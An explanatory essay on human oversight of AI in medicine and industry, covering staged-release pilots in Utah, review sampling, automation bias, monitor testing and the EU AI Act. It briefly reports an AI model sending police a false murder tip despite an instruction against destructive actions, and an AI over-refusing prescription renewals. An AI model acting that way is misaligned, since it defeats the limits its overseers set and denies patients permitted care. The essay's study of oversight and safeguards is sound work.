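A limit is much stronger if the model can't get around it. Anthropic told Claude not to submit anything destructive, and Claude sent the police a false murder tip anyway. Such an instruction relies on the model's judgement, but the limit is supposed to guard against errors in that judgement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that outside testers who attacked Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities, but that hard stops prevent it from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation. If those stops are separate from the model, they should hold even when somebody has manipulated the model.

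An AI that acts also needs a *safe state*, a condition in which it can remain without hurting anyone while people fix the problem. Stopping isn't always safe. A pump that stops delivering insulin lets the patient's glucose climb, and the rental cars that disabled themselves on ferries could not be driven off. For the insulin system, a better fallback might be to follow a fixed schedule that a doctor wrote in advance and call the nurse.

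Nine government cybersecurity and intelligence agencies from seven countries give similar advice for power stations, waterworks and other industrial plants. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US agency wrote with the other eight, recommends that plants decide in advance how badly an AI must perform before they return to conventional automation or manual control. It also warns that operators may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. Staff therefore need regular practice if manual control is to remain a reliable fallback.

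The agencies recommend logging an AI's inputs and outputs under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's. But a log can't protect anyone until someone reads it. Anthropic had a record of the police tip for 72 days before finding it. Suppose a new fault makes 2% of a controller's 200 daily doses wrong. Someone who reads the log daily and recognises the fault will find it after about 4 wrong doses. With weekly readings the number could reach 28, and after 72 days it would be 288. A hospital can therefore choose how often to read the log by deciding how many wrong doses it is prepared to discover at once.

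### Staged release in Utah

In a *staged release*, a system gets more freedom as evidence about it builds up. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced a Utah pilot in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Adults scan their faces with a phone and answer a questionnaire, and the AI chooses from preapproved topical treatments. It doesn't handle severe acne or prescribe pills.

In the first stage, a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, so the AI only advises. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the same software moves from advising to acting. It issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews every one afterwards. In the third stage, physicians review only a sample.

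Published accounts differ on how prescriptions are reviewed. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one approving physician in the first stage and a weekly review of a sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company's announcement, describes two physicians who independently approve each prescription, and a third stage with a monthly review of 10% of prescriptions plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a physician.

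To reach each new stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first condition isn't demanding, since Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. The second is weaker than it looks, because even if 500 patients have no serious event, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. The real rate for acne creams is probably far lower. But if a hospital used the same rule for insulin and saw no serious events in 500 doses, there could still be up to about 600 in the next 100,000 doses.

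Agreement is also tricky to count. In Doctronic's first five months, its physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. A second physician then reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases. Under a 95% rule, the AI would fail on the first figure and pass on the second. The second figure is also biased upwards, because no second physician checked for bad renewals among those the first had approved.

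Legion's pilot has stricter conditions. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 renewals and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before the company can switch to random monthly checks. The stricter conditions seem sensible, given that Legion's safety checks cover suicidality and mania.

### What a sample can detect

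If a share p of prescriptions are wrong and a physician checks n of them at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one wrong prescription is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the physician in the third stage checks 20 cases a week:

| Cases checked | If 1% of prescriptions are wrong | If 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (one week) | 18% | 64% |
| 80 (four weeks) | 55% | 98% |
| 300 (15 weeks) | 95% | Almost 100% |

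With an error rate of 1%, more than four in five weekly samples of 20 cases contain no error. The physician needs about 15 weeks to have a good chance of seeing one, and has to combine the results over that time, because one error in a single week's sample could easily be mistaken for an error rate of 5%. A physician who recognises only half of the wrong prescriptions has about a 10% chance of finding one in a given week.

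If physicians check 10% of the AI's prescriptions, the number they check depends on how many it issues. If it issues 3,000 a month, they check 300 and will very probably find an error within the month, though about 30 patients will have had a wrong prescription by then. If it issues 200 a month, they check only 20 and are less likely to find an error in that time.

Small samples are better at catching a sudden large fault. If an update made half the prescriptions wrong, reviewing the first 20 cases would almost certainly reveal it. Reviewing every side effect and escalation also helps find patients the AI may have hurt, but it could still miss someone whose rash wasn't acne and who gave up on the app when the cream didn't help.

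A weekly sample may be enough for acne creams, but a hospital shouldn't rely on one for insulin. The hospital has an advantage over Nolla because each patient's glucose readings show how the last doses worked. Software could pick out every episode of low glucose for a doctor to review the same day.

Who does the checking also matters. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its system and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. Liability gives the company a reason to look for errors, but the company also benefits from reaching the next stage, and its chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. The state's approval would be more credible if people outside the company had reviewed some of the cases themselves. In the refill pilot, the state has begun an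 independent review.

### Testing whether people catch wrong advice

A hospital can plant errors in an AI system's advice, as researchers do, to measure how often its own nurses accept them. It can do this in a simulator, or on the ward if separate software blocks the wrong dose before the pump delivers it.

Planting fifty errors gives a rough estimate of how often nurses accept them. If nurses accept 30, the true acceptance rate is probably between about 46% and 74%. That whole range is below the 87% at which advising became as hazardous as acting in the worked comparison. Fifty errors spread across a ward are too few to show which nurses need help.

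Planted errors may also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Nurses who see a wrong dose every shift will probably check more carefully, so the test could make them look safer than they normally are. The extra care is welcome, but they may also start to reject correct doses, so the hospital also has to track how often they accept correct advice.

Another remedy is to have the nurse decide on a dose before she sees the model's. Ziadeh and Knoche's review suggests that this reduces reliance on the AI, but some reliance remains. The West Point cadets and the pathologists all gave their own answer first, and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

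Deciding first can also make people too stubborn. In the worked comparison, nurses who behaved like the people in the data Berger and colleagues analysed let through more than twice as many wrong doses. The remedy therefore needs a rule for when the two doses differ, such as calling a second nurse who hasn't seen either dose.

Explanations have a poor record, as the tutoring experiment by Chen and colleagues showed. CISA and its partners recommend that operators ask for clear documentation of how an AI reaches its outputs, but consider it an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for industrial plants.

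The facts behind a recommended dose may be more useful than an argument for it. If the screen shows that the model counted a full lunch, a nurse who saw the patient vomit can tell immediately that 14 units is too much. A paragraph about the patient's insulin sensitivity would help her much less. This is a guess, and the hospital could test it with the same planted errors.

Refusing advice should take no more effort than accepting it. In the experiment with emissions tables, people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction meant extra work. A hospital that lets nurses accept a suggested dose with one click, but makes them write a reason for refusing it, may discourage them from correcting wrong doses. It could instead ask for reasons for a random sample of acceptances and refusals.

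Managers also have to protect the nurse's time and standing. If a manager questions her only when she overrules the software, she will soon stop overruling it. Treating mistaken refusals and mistaken acceptances as equally serious would remove one reason for her to go along with bad advice.

### Checking what a monitor doesn't flag

A monitor's false alarms are easy to find, because each one interrupts somebody. To find the errors a monitor misses, a hospital can have a pharmacist review a random sample of the doses the monitor didn't flag.

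Checking a sample of unflagged doses works better when misses are more common. In the worked comparison, 1,000 of the 94,100 unflagged doses were wrong, so a pharmacist who checked 300 would find about three. In the earlier example of rare errors, only one of 94,906 unflagged doses was wrong, and even a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 1% chance of including it.

The hospital therefore needs planted test cases for rare errors. If the monitor catches 60 in a row, the hospital can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of errors of that kind. The test cases have to resemble the hard cases in real life. If all 60 were sepsis patients with racing hearts, the hospital would not learn how well the monitor works for patients whose drugs slow the heart.

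A test should cover the whole path from the sensor to the person who responds, because a fault anywhere along it can silence the alarm. A nurse could enter 40 units on a spare pump that isn't connected to a patient and see whether the alert reaches the right phone.

Tests can be dangerous if the people who receive the alerts don't know about them. Carrying a replica gun past a school camera would test the software, the reviewers and the text messages. But at Kenwood High School, an alert that reviewers had already cancelled still led to a police call, so a school would have to warn the police and the principal first.

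The number of alerts should depend on how many of them staff can properly check. If nurses can spare two hours for every 100,000 doses and each alert takes 30 seconds, they can check 240. Of the three thresholds compared earlier, the low one produces 5,094 alerts and the medium one 181, so the medium one fits. It misses 19 errors, compared with one at the low threshold, so the hospital needs another safeguard for those, such as a hard limit on the pump. If the hospital instead chose the low threshold and assumed that nurses would check all 5,094 alerts, those errors, and probably many more, would have no safeguard.

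An independent monitor has its own sensor and data feed where possible, and preferably a model trained on different data. CISA and its partners recommend that plants send data out to an AI instead of giving it lasting access to the control network. This is mainly to guard against hackers, but it also prevents a faulty monitor from disturbing the equipment. The agencies also suggest training operators to check an AI's output against other sensors or their own senses, which could catch a fault that the AI and its usual sensor share.

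Each alert needs one person who has to respond to it, and a deputy for when that person is away. A cancellation should reach everyone who got the alert, in a form as hard to overlook as the alert was.

Assigning someone to respond to warnings doesn't ensure that they will. At the Penda clinics in Kenya, each red warning already went to the clinician treating the patient, but the clinics needed coaching and faster software to get more of them resolved.

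### What the AI Act and the cyber agencies ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood after the July 2026 amendments. Companies that supply these systems must enable the people overseeing them, as far as is appropriate, to:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and detect malfunctions;
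2. remain aware of automation bias, particularly if the system provides information or recommendations for decisions;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. disregard, override or reverse the output;
5. interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Like the Act's other high-risk duties, these don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

The list suits systems that act or advise better than systems that monitor. When a monitor misses something, there is no output to override, and a stop button would only remove the protection. The duty to enable people to detect malfunctions helps most, since it could cover a monitor that has silently stopped working.

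The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but awareness of the bias is a weak defence against it. Alberdi and colleagues found that software can mislead even people who distrust it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law concentrates on the companies that provide AI and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a vendor can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many patients each nurse has. Another part of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include time, though that provision doesn't mention it.

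For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, *Article 14* requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each would accept 30% of wrong matches and their errors were independent, 9% would get past both. In practice the figure would probably be higher, since both people will tend to accept a face that resembles a suspect's. European or national law can waive the rule for police, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match could be especially harmful.

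In their voluntary guidance, the nine agencies say that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, because such models may be unreliable and can make things up. They are less strict about AI that controls equipment, advising plants to limit active control without a person in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where an AI changes the control logic, the agencies suggest building in points at which a person has to step in, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold.

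Under this advice, using a language model to decide when to shut down an overheating reactor would be more objectionable than using one to adjust the reactor's flow with an operator's approval. That reverses the usual ranking of monitoring and acting because, much as in the comparison of the AI and the float switch, the last line of defence should be something engineers can test thoroughly. The guidance does not rule out AI that only raises alerts, and its examples of industrial uses include models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and warn operators.

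The agencies also advise operators to compare an AI's expected false positives with the base rate of true ones, the calculation that showed why 98% of the dose checker's alerts could be false. They suggest that as a plant gains experience, its safety thresholds can shift from fixed set points to detecting unusual patterns. That could reveal more complicated faults, but a plant that gave up its fixed limits would lose the protection that is easiest to test, so it would do better to keep them and add pattern detection.

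### What oversight costs

If a nurse worked out all 30 of her doses before looking at the model's, she would spend the two hours that the software was meant to save. Doing this for three doses chosen at random would take 12 minutes. It would keep her in practice and give the hospital data on how often she and the model disagree, but it wouldn't protect the other 27 patients.

The hospital can get more protection from the same checking time by focusing on the doses that could do the most harm. For example, when the model recommends more than 10 units or more than double the previous dose, the software might hide the recommendation until the nurse has entered her own dose. This rule would catch the jump from 4 units to 14, but it would miss a recommendation of 8 units for a patient who needs 4, so the random checks are still worth keeping.

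Nolla offers treatment from $4.99 a month, which would hardly pay for one physician to study each case, let alone two. The company can presumably afford full approval only temporarily, so it has a strong reason to want the later stages. That incentive doesn't make those stages unsafe, but it does mean that the evidence for moving to them should come from a test the company could fail.

Too much caution also leaves doctors spending time on cases the AI could have handled, and patients may wait longer for their drugs. Doctronic's AI declined to recommend renewal in 28% of cases, and reviewing physicians judged 31% of those decisions overly cautious, which is about 9% of all requests. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. But the physicians agreed with the other 69% of the refusals, and loosening the system could let some of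 those through. The company would have to check both groups again after the change.

Some AI systems won't be worth having once an organisation accounts for the money and staff time needed to supervise them. If a hospital can't spare the time for nurses to check the model's advice, and an interlock can't make up for the missing checks, the hospital is better off without the model. Keeping the software and dropping the checks would save money at first, but a serious overdose would wipe out the savings.

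### Is "a human in the loop" enough?

Many policies require "a human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in the decision or can step in. This requirement can't ensure much, because the nurse who works out every dose herself and the Tempe operator who was looking at her phone both satisfy it.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work by Sterz and others, who argue that an overseer is effective only under four conditions. The person must have the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the problem, control over their own actions (they can't be exhausted or drunk, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. The Polish job-centre clerks had the means to intervene, but some feared their supervisors' reaction. Waymo's remote assistant also had the means, but gave the wrong answer about the school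 bus.

Faas and colleagues studied what supervising an AI is like by running workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred strategies such as learning where the AI was weak and looking there, or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops were small and explored people's experiences, so they don't show that these strategies catch more errors. But a school that asks a teacher to review every AI grade at that pace is asking for something that participants who tried it found they couldn't do well.

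Even an overseer who meets all four conditions may make the same mistakes as the model, so someone still has to measure how many errors the overseer stops.

A better rule would state a testable result. For example, a hospital might require nurses on a particular ward, during a normal shift, to reject at least 90% of planted recommendations that are more than 5 units too high. For a monitor, it might require a named person to respond to 95% of test alerts within five minutes. If the staff fail the test, the hospital can give them more time or better information and try again, or install an interlock.

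Some dangers, such as a crash that is a second away, leave no time for a person to intervene. The people who can oversee an emergency brake are the engineers who set its limits and test it beforehand, and whoever reads the records after it fires.
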